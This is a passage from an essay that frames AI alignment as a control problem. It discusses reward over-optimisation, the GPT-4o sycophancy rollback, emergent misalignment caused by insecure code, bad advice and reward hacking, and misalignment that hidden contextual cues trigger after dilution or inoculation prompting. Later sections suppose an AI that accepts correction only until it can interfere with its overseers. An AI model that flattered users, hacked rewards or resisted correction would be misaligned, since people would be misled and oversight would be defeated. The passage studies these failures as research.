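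The view therefore needs a function from cases to verdicts. This is closer to Conant and Ashby's mapping from states to responses than to Francis and Wonham's generator of signals. Wonham's proof also doesn't cover a loop with such a function, because it assumes that the controller receives only the error. The internal model principle suggests why a list of verdicts would fail, but it doesn't prove that developers must have the function.

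### Keeping the law in people's heads

The principle also requires exact tracking, which nobody expects of an AI. If approximate tracking is enough, people can keep reporting errors, and the law can remain in their heads. The developers then need only a way to change the AI in response to those reports. A family can turn up a thermostat without explaining what makes a room comfortable, and it can likewise correct its assistant about the grocery orders without explaining its idea of privacy.

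The cost is that the AI makes mistakes until somebody objects. Suppose that n new kinds of case appear each week, that the AI handles a share p of them wrongly, that each kind comes up f times a day, and that people take d days to notice a mistake and correct it. The number of mistakes per week is then about

n × p × f × d.

If five new kinds appear each week, a fifth of them are handled wrongly, each kind occurs 100 times a day, and correcting each kind takes three days, there are 300 mistakes a week. A model of values that halved p, the fraction handled wrongly, would reduce this to 150. Noticing and correcting mistakes twice as fast would have the same effect, so within this range a better model and faster feedback are substitutes.

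The substitution fails for cases that people can't judge. Suppose the AI handles some kinds of case wrongly, and people never recognise the mistake in one out of ten of those kinds. The unrecognised kinds accumulate, and after a year there are about five, causing about 3,500 mistakes a week, compared with 270 a week that people notice and correct. Faster feedback doesn't reduce the unrecognised mistakes, and neither does asking more people if they all lack the same knowledge.

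A model of values would help most in these cases, but it is also hardest to check there. A model trained on human verdicts has to extrapolate to them, and no human verdict is available to compare with the result.

### What happens when the stand-in is wrong

Training already uses a stand-in for people's judgement, the reward model, because people are too slow to score every output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual failure, over-optimisation, in which real quality rises at first and then falls as training pushes the score up. The book distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. An over-optimised model does get better at earning the score, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. The model may, for instance, write long and confident answers that are no more helpful. Gao and colleagues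 had earlier measured the effect for learned reward models. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that the gap between score and quality grows predictably with the strength of optimisation.

A simple case shows why the curve bends. Let x be how agreeable an assistant is, and suppose that users' immediate approval equals x while the real benefit to them is x − x²/20. Up to x = 10, more agreeableness improves both. Beyond that, approval keeps rising while the benefit falls, returning to zero at x = 20. A loop with integral action and an approval target of 20 would settle there with zero measured error, and better control would only bring it there sooner.

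An imperfect score does not always cause this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds. The paper cites work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

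Experimenters usually study over-optimisation by treating one scorer as the truth, or "gold standard", training the AI on a proxy for it and plotting both scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) did this with learned proxy reward models of three sizes. Its method discourages outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, and both scores kept rising at all three sizes. This suggests that much of the damage comes from extrapolation, although the paper offers that only as one possible explanation. The remedy is also a problem for anyone who hopes that a reward model contains the rule behind people's verdicts, since it works by keeping the AI close to familiar cases.

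The same experiments included a rival method that holds the proxy score near a chosen threshold. It kept this measured output steady, but the gold score, which was the quantity that mattered, kept changing. The same problem arose in the Pearson chapter's example of the worker who kept his thermometer under the cold tap.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports over-optimisation even when the proxy is a written rubric instead of a learned reward model. In one run, a model trained on medical questions was tested on a different benchmark, HealthBench-Hard. The proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240 of training, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined, and was below its peak at step 600, while the proxy climbed to 72% and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On a pair of science datasets, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

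Retraining the learned reward model helps up to a point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of training with a gold-standard reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the learned reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. This favours keeping human judges involved throughout training, though the simulated judges were right by definition, and human judges may keep making the same mistake in every round.

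The problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

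The tests missed the sycophancy for related reasons. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings used in training, so it had the same flaw as the signal it should have checked. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

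By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' delay exposed many people to the mistake.

The episode supports the view in one respect, since approval turned out to be a poor stand-in for what is good for users. The testers who noticed the problem were also a better guide to the intended behaviour than the metrics. But the correction needed no new model of values. People saw that the behaviour had got worse, and OpenAI restored a version they had found acceptable. This works only when such a version exists and somebody recognises the fault.

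### Whether language models already supply the model

The main objection to the view's practical importance is that a good model of human values may now be easy to obtain. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, noted that people at MIRI used to treat specifying human values as a hard problem in its own right. Soares had illustrated the problem with Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Barnett argued that GPT-4 generally does what its users mean and can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person.

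Barnett argued that developers could soon use a model like GPT-4 as an explicit "human value function", because GPT-4 gives its judgements when asked. An AI might understand values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent, and developers then couldn't use its understanding. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand people, and he accepted that developers would still have the problem of making an AI care about the function.

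In a comment on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict human judgements. He thought it was hard to shape an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of value made this harder because those preferences would have to include something complicated. He compared better predictions of human judgement to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real part of the machine if anybody could build one, but progress on them is no reason to expect success.

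Another commenter tried to locate the disagreement by suggesting that if values are complex, an AI is unlikely to end up with the right ones by chance, but a short instruction to ask GPT what is good might now be enough to identify them. Barnett agreed that this was a reasonably accurate summary of his position. Someone replied that an instruction to phone a random stranger and ask what is good is just as short, and no one thinks that it solves alignment. Others answered that a stranger lacks the context and can't keep up, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own reasoning.

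A more technical objection in the same discussion is that as a model's picture of the world improves, training can point more easily to human values, but also to every other goal. Which goal training selects depends on how simple the right one is compared with wrong ones that produce the same behaviour in training. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* agrees that an AI can know what honesty means without being motivated by it, but argues that AIs which acquire human-like concepts early are more likely to end up with motivations built from them.

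Much of this dispute arises because the two arguments address different loops. Barnett's argument is strongest for the correction loop, where developers need a way to compare an AI's behaviour with what people want. A language model can make that comparison without having any values of its own. Yudkowsky's reply concerns the action loop, where the AI must act on human values and not merely report them. If both are right, developers can measure the error fairly easily, and their main difficulty is making the AI respond as they intend.

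The experiments on over-optimisation limit Barnett's part of the argument. A judge may be as good as an ordinary person on ordinary cases and still fail on the cases an optimiser selects because the judge overrates them. Vojta Kovarik, a commenter who raised this objection, granted that current language models do care about our preferences, but said the question had always been whether powerful AIs would do so robustly, including under much stronger optimisation. Barnett's evidence was about models following everyday requests, so it doesn't settle that question.

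Yudkowsky also doubted that everyday morality is the right target. He would prefer to give a powerful AI goals such as having a low impact or accepting correction. People don't hold these as values in ordinary life, so he thinks they are missing from the training data. A commenter answered that the data does contain these concepts, because people discuss them. If so, a language model could help specify such goals, although people would have few examples for checking its judgments.

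### Targets written in words

Some developers now state their target in public documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and what Anthropic calls a constitution for its Claude models. A document like this is a reference in the control sense, because people can compare an AI's behaviour with it. It can also contain general principles that apply to cases no list of verdicts includes.

But somebody has to interpret a text to apply it, so part of the model of values stays with the interpreter. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and noted that guidelines for AI often describe values vaguely, so developers have to interpret them in context and may do so inconsistently. More precise wording would leave less to interpret, but it would bring back the problem of the cauldron, because the writers can't foresee every situation.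 McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI agents, which fits a document that its owners expect to revise.

OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode shows how much the Model Spec left to judgement. Training considered whether answers agreed with the document, whether they were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them, and OpenAI had to decide how to weigh these considerations. Before release, testers who knew the document well tried the model, and OpenAI says their work also involved judgement and taste. A document can discourage flattery, but someone still has to decide when encouragement becomes flattery, and the answer may differ between a nervous student and a person about to stop taking their medication.

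The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. As a target, the Spec was correct on this point, but no test that could block the release checked the model's behaviour against it, so it had no effect on the decision. OpenAI later wrote that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations to back them, and it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

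## The view that correction requires a model of the AI

A developer who can recognise every mistake an AI makes still has to remove those mistakes. In the correction loop the AI is the plant, so a model of the AI is a plant model, which represents how the AI's behaviour changes when developers train it. People who think correction requires such a model point out that developers train an AI on some cases but care about many others, and that nobody can yet say reliably how the training affects behaviour in those other cases.

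### What a training step does to other cases

A neural network is a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To correct a network, developers usually collect examples of the behaviour they want. An algorithm then computes whether raising each weight slightly would improve the network's score on those examples, moves all the weights a little in the improving direction, and repeats. The list of computed directions, called the gradient, is accurate for small steps, so developers know the control direction and have an excellent plant model for the examples themselves.

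The gradient for the training examples gives no information about other cases. For example, a toy network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, might score y = w₁ + w₂ on the training examples and z = w₁ − 3w₂ in some new situation. The gradient of y is (1, 1), so training raises both weights equally. Raising each by 0.5 improves y by 1 and changes z by 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Developers who measured only y would count this as a success. Raising w₁ alone by 1 would have improved both scores.

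In general, a small training step of size η changes z by about

η ∇y·∇z,

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up. Here the sum is (1 × 1) + (1 × −3) = −2, and its sign is the control direction for the new situation. Anyone who can score the new situation can compute that sign. The difficulty is with situations that nobody has thought of, or that nobody knows how to score. In a real network the gradients also change as training goes on, so a sign that holds for the first step may not hold for the thousandth.

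Yudkowsky and Soares describe AIs as grown rather than designed. Engineers write the training algorithm and choose the data, but they don't choose the weights one by one, so they can't look up what a given weight is for.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make this point more generally in *You Are What You Eat*. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently on other inputs. Testing doesn't remove the problem, because the two networks may also agree on all the test cases. The paper concludes that alignment needs a science of how patterns in data produce structures inside a network, and how those structures determine behaviour in new situations.

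Data may also fail to produce the intended rule even when that rule fits the data best. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues show how with singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. Suppose that the data allows a simple but misaligned rule U and a complex but aligned rule V. After n examples, a Bayesian learner's log-odds in favour of U are about

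Δλ·log n − δ·n,

where Δλ measures how much more complex V is and δ is the extra loss that U incurs per example, on average. Since n grows faster than log n, V wins in the end. But the learner prefers U for as long as n/log n is less than Δλ/δ.

Let Δλ be 10, and suppose that the rules differ on one example in a hundred, where U loses 1 unit. Then δ is 0.01, and the learner prefers the misaligned rule until it has seen about 9,100 examples. If the rules differ on only one example in a thousand, it needs about 117,000. In both cases only about a hundred of the examples tell the two rules apart. Developers who knew where the rules diverge could train on such examples alone, and the formula then gives about 36. (It holds only for large n, and Δλ depends on the data, so 36 is a very rough guide.)

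Here a model of the AI mostly reduces the amount of data needed, and developers without one could collect more data instead. More data doesn't help if the distinguishing cases never occur in training, because δ is then zero and the learner selects the simple rule however many examples it is trained on.

The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small statistical tasks as evidence that the idea still applies to them. The networks first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one, as the theory predicts. But the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised the training data. A preference for simplicity can therefore help. It threatens alignment only if the intended behaviour is more complex than some substitute that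 looks similar in training, as Yudkowsky's account of human values would imply.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to answer the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. Engineers built the first engines by tinkering. As they pushed engines to higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison also partly supports the objection, because engineers managed without a theory as long as conditions stayed ordinary.

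A commenter on *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* made a related objection to Millidge's comparison between aligning an AI and steering a rocket. The commenter wrote that we can't plot a realistic course towards good values and keep to it because we don't know the "relevant physics" of self-improvement. Most of Millidge's suggestions, the commenter argued, amounted to learning that physics, which was the hard part. Millidge had already granted that correction requires some knowledge of how the system responds. He wrote that turning up a dial labelled "go left" must move the system left, and that anyone whose dial moves it right is "doomed from the beginning". But he considers this requirement very far from a full understanding of the dynamics.

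### Following an AI and steering it

The internal model principle might seem to prove that correcting an AI requires a model of it. Alignment researchers have adapted Wonham's version of the principle to a friendly AI overseeing a more powerful one that nobody can interpret. If the friendly AI had to contain a model of the powerful one, people could study the friendly AI to learn about the powerful one.

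Let x be the state of the powerful AI and α(x) its next state. The overseer receives a report on x, and that report becomes the overseer's own state. Wonham's argument then shows, under conditions much like his error feedback and detectability, that the overseer mirrors the powerful AI and has at least as many states as it does. This is a strange result when a weak AI oversees a strong one.

In this proof, the powerful AI takes the place of the exosystem. The AI's next state α(x) depends only on its current state x, so the overseer can't influence it. For example, suppose a target moves around a ring of squares, one square to the right at each step. A pursuer stands still until the target reaches its square, then moves right at the same speed. From then on, the two are always in the same position, and the target moves as it would have moved alone.

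Correcting an AI means acting on it, so its next state must be α(x, u), where x is its current state and u is the correction. Suppose an AI behaves well on odd days and badly on even days, and has one button that makes it behave well every day and another that makes it behave badly every day. An overseer that mirrors the AI can predict its behaviour perfectly without containing any information about which button to press. Someone who knows which button is right can correct the AI without knowing what day it is.

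The theorem therefore supports the claim that an overseer needs a model of an AI to keep predicting its behavior without new observations. This claim doesn't apply when the overseer can keep observing the AI, and the theorem doesn't establish what a person must know to correct the AI.

### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

How much developers need to know about an AI's response depends on how often training surprises them. The best-known surprise is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small, specialised data set. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the set as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical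 advice in conversations unrelated to code, whereas one might have expected it only to write insecure code.

Other researchers have found the effect with other data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found more misalignment after training on incorrect advice than on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice, though a person reading the two data sets would probably guess the reverse. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Over 95% of the model's answers were aligned before the fine-tuning, and more than 40% were misaligned after it.

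Even harmless data can cause some emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found it in models trained to express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not in models trained on popular tastes.

The same data can also affect two models differently. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary chat data mixed in. Of the six resulting models, only Qwen trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers at a significant rate (18%). Gemma trained on the same advice gave almost none. So developers can't assume that a data set is safe for one model because it did no harm to another.

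Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes. The training answers still contained insecure code, but the researchers found no emergent misalignment in their tests. The wording of the requests changed what the model learned from the code. A developer who thought of training only as showing a model which outputs to produce would have no reason to expect this.

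In these experiments, people deliberately trained models on poor answers. But models can also learn bad behaviour through reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task. A model might write code that passes the supplied tests but fails on any other input. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that broad misalignment can arise this way too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern, with misalignment rising clearly once models began to hack and no such rise in runs that never learned to. As with the two-weight network, training improved the target score while behaviour elsewhere got worse.

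### Corrections that hide the fault

Two obvious remedies are to dilute the bad data with good data and to train on good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that both make models look aligned on the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They then altered the questions to resemble the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on recipes that contained poison only when they also contained fish, then asked the models questions with a maritime theme. In another, they trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat, then asked the models to format their answers as Python strings.

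| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

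For GPT-4o, raising the share of good data from 10% to 80% barely reduced misalignment on the altered questions. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. Models trained on good data afterwards could also still misbehave on code-like questions, even after 10,000 examples of good chat. Dubiński and colleagues note that MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied reward hacking at Anthropic, had found that misalignment similarly depended on context in a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

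These results also cast doubt on whether the five models in *Activation Oracles* that seemed unaffected really were. The paper credits the chat data with suppressing emergent misalignment, but a test without cues from the training data might have missed it.

On some questions, even the direction of the effect changed. When Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4o what it would want if it had one wish, more insecure code in training led to fewer misaligned answers over part of the range. They trained six models at each of the key mixtures, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Averaged over all the questions, misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code. A developer who removed insecure code in that part of the range would therefore reduce misalignment on average but increase it on some questions.

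The fault showed up as soon as the questions contained the right cue, so someone who thinks a measured error is enough could reasonably blame the tests rather than ignorance of the AI. But a tester has to choose the cue, and Dubiński and colleagues chose theirs on the hypothesis that an AI can learn to misbehave only in contexts that resemble its training data, which is already a small part of a model of the AI.

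### Asking for the bad behaviour

The third remedy that Dubiński and colleagues examined is inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied this method at the same time, in separate papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

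Tan and colleagues tried this on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary training on these answers taught Qwen2.5-7B both habits. When the training prompts included an instruction to respond in Spanish, the model answered new questions in capitalised English 75% of the time under one neutral prompt and 35% under another, although no training answer was in English. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, it answered in uncapitalised Spanish at least 96% of the time.

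They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. They applied the same method to emergent misalignment with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Models trained with it still wrote insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. The teaching requests in Betley and colleagues' control may have worked the same way. When Tan and colleagues told a model from that experiment that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity, it gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none.

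So developers can make a model better behaved by instructing it to be evil during training. Someone who judged the instruction by its plain meaning would expect it to make the model behave worse.

The explanation is useful, but the details are hard to predict from it. Instructions containing the word "malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" had much less effect. In another experiment, models picked up a liking for owls from lists of numbers that an owl-loving model had generated. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, but an instruction to love birds did not.

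The effect also depends on what a model has learned before, just as a plant's response to an input depends on its state in control theory. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" speaks German and "Bob" speaks Spanish, and then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice." The model still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, training under the same prompt led the model to speak German as Bob too.

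*Shallow Beliefs* reports a failure that no one would have expected from the explanation alone. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents to believe that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. Their tests indicated that the model acquired the belief, and it expressed the belief much more often than the original model did, even in debate and under adversarial prompting. But the belief did not protect the model against emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompts that, to a person, convey much the same message as the documents did keep misalignment close to the level of models that had never learned to hack.

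Inoculation also leaves some of the misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the training instruction can trigger it, even when they mean the opposite, and Tan and colleagues got misaligned answers with "You write secure code". Training a model on its own outputs, or on answers that include reasoning, reduced this misalignment but did not eliminate it. This matters in practice because, according to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

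### Forecasts from a partial model

Developers may not need to understand all this if they can predict what a training run will do. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it works as an inoculation during training. So developers can compare candidate prompts on the model before training, without knowing what its weights do. This comparison predicts which prompts will work better, but not how well the best one will work or what effects will remain after training.

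Other forecasts use activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in these activations that correspond to character traits. Their preventative steering method changes activations during training, and Tan and colleagues list it as an alternative to inoculation.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. They also found moderate to high overlap between how training shifted activations on the training prompts and on the test questions, which may partly explain why bad advice on one topic affects answers on others. The forecast helps identify which questions a harmful data set will damage most, but a developer choosing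 among new data sets first needs a different prediction, namely which ones are harmful.

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* uses this method to adjust emergent misalignment. Developers must have a behaviour in mind before they can apply it.

Developers can also train a copy of the model on the new data and test the copy, just as the engineer raises the input a little and waits to see where the output settles. This requires no theory of the AI and works on the model in question, but it shows the direction of change only for the behaviours the developers test.

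### One sign for each behaviour

For a stable plant with one input and one output, the control direction is a single sign. An AI has many behaviours, and each kind of training may affect all of them. The knowledge needed to correct it is therefore closer to the matrix in the example of two rooms with badly routed ducts, where each heater worked as intended in its own room but the loop failed because of its effect on the other room. Emergent misalignment is a similar fault, because training had its intended effect on the model's code but caused problems in the rest of its behaviour.

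The researchers in these experiments made progress without a full model of the AI. Tan and colleagues found a remedy from a rough idea of how training generalises, and Wichers and colleagues could rank prompts by a simple measurement. In control theory, too, the designer's matrix can be approximate. The experiments are small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues say of their own, so they show that training can backfire but not how often it does in practice. On this evidence, developers need to know roughly how each correction affects behaviours it isn't aimed at, which is more than one sign but much less than an understanding of every weight.

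However, this kind of rough knowledge goes out of date. The effects differed between Qwen and Gemma, changed with earlier training and depended on cues in the prompt, so developers have to keep measuring them. They can do that only for behaviours they know how to test. For other behaviours, they have to infer the sign of the effect from some account of how behaviour in tested cases relates to behaviour in untested ones. The argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues is strongest for these behaviours.

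## The view that a measured error is enough

Low-gain integral control needs only the sign of the plant's response, and some people expect correcting an AI to require similarly little knowledge. They think developers can keep an AI on course by repeatedly measuring how far it has drifted and pushing it back, without a complete account of human values or of how the AI works. Beren Millidge made this case in February 2025 in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*. He was writing about AIs that keep learning while in use, and eventually about AIs that build their own successors.

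### Aiming a rocket and steering one

Millidge thinks alignment theorists make a mistake when they require the first self-improving AI to have exactly the right values, and then despair of anyone loading those values precisely enough or preserving them afterwards. He compares them to physicists in an imagined world whose engineers have never thought of feedback. The engineers plan to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle and letting it coast. Turbulence and small variations in thrust shift the angle, the rocket misses by millions of kilometres, and the physicists conclude that nobody can aim a spacecraft at a planet. Millidge accepts their reasoning given that plan, but real spacecraft arrive because they measure their course on the way and correct it.

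Feedback makes the starting point much less important. Take the unstable plant from earlier,

y(t+1) = 1.2y(t) + b·u(t),

with b = 1 and a target of zero. Without control, a starting error of 0.01 grows to about 91 in 50 steps. The rule u = −0.7y halves the error at every step, so even a starting error of 100 falls below 0.1 in ten steps.

Feedback still can't correct the error from every starting point. Millidge's example is a rocket launched straight at the ground. In the plant, limiting the input also makes some errors impossible to correct. If u can't exceed 3 in either direction, the controller can correct any error smaller than 15, but larger errors grow whatever it does. Millidge suggests that current models such as Claude may be aligned well enough to start within the range that feedback can correct.

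Feedback control can also work with a poor model of the plant. Engineers often get good results from PID control, which adds a term for the error's rate of change to the proportional and integral terms. Treating a nonlinear plant as linear near its target also often works well, because a controller that keeps the plant near the target helps keep the approximation accurate. Millidge infers that developers don't need a full understanding of self-improvement if they start the system near good behaviour and keep it there.

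He adds that a controller can be far simpler than the thing it controls. A PID controller can balance a pole on a moving cart, and hunger and thirst steer complicated animals fairly well. This gives him some hope that relatively simple AIs could keep a superintelligence in check. The examples support that hope less well than they support the claim about simplicity, because a pole doesn't plan around its controller, and people on diets, who do plan around their hunger, sometimes manage to resist it.

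### What the loop still needs

Millidge thinks feedback needs sensors, and he suggests evaluations, simulated situations, red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour) and interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers mean. Developers can read every weight and activation, so in theory they can observe almost everything about the AI, but he says that making use of this will probably take significant advances in interpretability.

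The loop also needs actuators, such as further training, activation steering or direct editing of the network. Together, these must be able to counteract every kind of drift. If the only available training makes a model both more honest and more cautious, developers can't use it to repair a model that is dishonest but already too cautious.

Developers must then define a target and a way to measure the distance from it, and know which way each actuator moves the AI. They must also keep delays short, because the plant keeps changing while the controller waits. Millidge therefore proposes pausing the AI after each round of self-improvement until the testers have finished, which isn't possible with a rocket in flight. He expects an AI that is mostly aligned to accept the pause, or at least not to fight it. Even if pausing were impossible, people would still have time to test and retrain the AI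 if each round took weeks or months.

Of these requirements, the defined target is a small reference model, and knowledge of each actuator's direction is a small plant model. Millidge also recommends research into roughly how an AI's values might shift during self-improvement, which would add to the plant model. So he claims that developers need little of either model. His disagreement with people who demand a model of values or of the AI is mainly about how much is enough.

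### Vague targets, sudden jumps and uncooperative AIs

One commenter on Millidge's post thought we lack even a measured error, because we have only a vague idea of the set point and no reliable way to tell how close a model is to it. If we had both, the commenter argued, control theory would be unnecessary, because developers could follow a gradient and change the weights until the model reached the set point.

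But following a gradient is already feedback control, and the weights hold a running total of past corrections, much like an integrator. The commenter is right that developers often lack a trustworthy score.

The commenter also cited Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people optimise it, and said that feedback control can't help because a controller is only as good as its feedback. Over-optimised reward models are an example. Millidge had recommended using many kinds of sensor, which helps as long as they don't all miss the same things.

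Another commenter doubted that an AI would drift gradually enough to be steered. Self-improvement proceeds by finite changes, a small change may have a large effect, and crossing a capability threshold can make earlier trends misleading. Testing after every round would reveal such a jump only after it had happened, which may be too late if the jump is large. In the plant with an input limit of 3, the controller can recover from a sudden error of 10 but not from one of 20, however quickly it detects the error.

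The most serious objection came from someone who liked most of the post but thought it misdescribed the pessimists. On this commenter's account, they don't claim that a slightly misaligned AI drifts further with each generation. They claim that the first AI already has the wrong goals, and that it accepts correction only because it is too weak to work out what it would gain by getting rid of people. Its smarter successors work this out and stop accepting correction. (The commenter doesn't share this view, and put the chance that future AIs will keep doing what they say at about 67%.)

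In that scenario the measured error is small at first, so the loop has little to correct. By the time a large error appears, the AI has a reason to interfere with the sensors and actuators. Millidge advises starting with an AI that is well aligned and accepts correction, and he expects such an AI to want to stay aligned. That is a reasonable answer if developers can tell such an AI from one that merely behaves well for now. They can't do so from a behavioural error signal, so his argument depends heavily on his hopes for interpretability.

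### What a guarantee would require

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, also wants alignment researchers to use control theory, but for a different reason. Evaluations and red-teaming give evidence that an AI is safe under particular conditions, but they don't prove anything about the wider range of conditions it will meet. Control engineers can sometimes prove that a loop stays stable or that a system never reaches a dangerous state. Perrier also argues that researchers have no common way to compare their methods or predict how those methods interfere with one another, and proposes sorting the methods into ten layers, from computer hardware to social institutions.

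Perrier illustrates the approach with a toy version of training. The weights w change by a chosen update u plus some noise, and a safety score y depends on the weights:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise
y(t) = c·w(t) + noise.

The list of numbers c gives each weight's contribution to the score. Perrier combines a feedback rule with a Kalman filter, which estimates the weights from the scores. By standard theory, no other controller has a lower expected cost than this combination.

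The guarantee depends on knowing c, which is a complete plant model for that score. In a real network, developers have only the gradient. Many changes to the weights also have no effect on a single score. In the two-weight network from earlier, noise that lowered w₁ by 1 and raised w₂ by 1 would leave the measured score y unchanged, so the filter couldn't detect it, but z, the score in the new situation, would fall by 4. If the noise affects the two weights independently, such hidden shifts accumulate and the filter's uncertainty about them grows without limit.

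Perrier answers the objection that modern networks are too complex for control theory by arguing that engineers developed stochastic and robust control for systems they couldn't fully describe, and that approximate models can still yield useful bounds. Perrier's reply on Goodhart's law is that it affects every kind of optimisation, and that robust methods can allow for attempts to game a measure. But robust control, as Perrier describes it, handles *bounded* uncertainty, so somebody has to specify in advance how wrong the measure might be, which nobody can yet do for human values. Perrier's guarantees therefore require more modelling than Millidge's loop does, and people who like the loop because it needs so little can't expect it to provide those guarantees.

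### AI agents as the controller

One commenter on Millidge's post guessed that over 80% of feedback control on AIs would consist of human oversight and using one AI to help align the next. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a large trial of using AI to help align AI in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Another version of the paper is more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

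They had AI agents train ten faults out of small open models, one fault at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received scores from a separate evaluator and tried again.

Three to five tests, mostly drawn from public benchmarks, defined each fault. On each test the evaluator computed the share of the gap to a perfect score that the new training had closed:

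(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

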